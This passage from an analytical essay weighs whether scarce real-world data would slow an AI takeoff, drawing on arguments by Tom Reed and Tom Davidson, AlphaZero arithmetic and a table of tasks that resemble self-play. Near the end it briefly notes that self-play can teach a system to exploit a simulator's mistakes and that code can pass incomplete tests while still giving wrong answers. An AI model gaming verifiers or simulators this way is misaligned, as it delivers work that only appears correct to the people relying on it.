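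In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, makes a broader version of the objection. He argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn from experience, such as managing huge computing clusters and making the chips that run in them. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run, so models lack the data to learn it efficiently.

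Reed gives the chipmaker TSMC as an example. Even if all its employees wore cameras and explained their work aloud, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, sees a similar constraint in his business. Each environment needs experts to design its tasks, and few are available to hire.

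Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. An AI that automated its own research might find an equally efficient learning algorithm, develop it on digital tasks, and then need only a little real-world data. Buying outside data may also help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on it.

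The teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to discover a way to do it. A teenager also brings years of experience in seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Game-training experiments provide little support for the idea that a model could learn a general skill in a digital environment and use it elsewhere, because most gains so far seem to come from better use of skills the model already had.

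A rough calculation shows why efficiency matters. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If each game had taken a day and 5,000 had run at once, training would have lasted about 24 years. A learner that needed a hundredth as many games would have finished in about three months. Davidson's argument depends on a reduction of roughly this kind. Reed's objection still applies where nobody can run 5,000 trials at once, or where a trial takes years to produce a result.

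Slow data collection would delay progress without setting a ceiling, so Reed and Davidson disagree mainly about timing. A forecast by Dwarkesh Patel, which Salvaggio quotes, includes a similar delay. In November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, but allowed until 2030 for it to match the best experts in every field.

### Which tasks resemble games

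Games combine a best possible result, a cheap verifier and unlimited practice. Few other tasks have all three.

| Task | Best possible result | Verifier | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | perfect play | the rules, at once | unlimited |
| A fixed list of theorems in Lean | a proof of every provable theorem | a proof checker | unlimited attempts at the same targets |
| Making a given program run faster | a shortest running time, usually unknown | tests and a timer | nearly unlimited |
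| Designing a better way to train AI | unknown | small experiments, then full-size training runs | limited by compute |
| Developing a drug | a cure without side effects | clinical trials lasting years | limited by patients and time |
| Running a company | unknown | profits over many years, partly due to luck | very little |

Making programs faster is the closest match to self-play outside games and formal proofs. A model can propose thousands of changes, run the tests, and keep the fastest version that passes. Even here, a program may pass an incomplete set of tests and still give wrong answers in use.

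In the drug and company examples, a system could be far below the best possible result and still improve slowly, because it has to wait to learn whether its last decision was right. A simulator would speed this up only as far as its results matched reality. Where they didn't, self-play would teach the system to exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as KataGo's adversary exploited mistakes in KataGo's play.

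Some results in AI research take much longer to check than others. A model can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, but a training method that works in small experiments may fail in a full-size run that takes weeks and uses a large share of a company's processors. Self-play results are therefore a better guide to how quickly AI will improve the code than to how quickly it will learn which methods are worth a full-size run.
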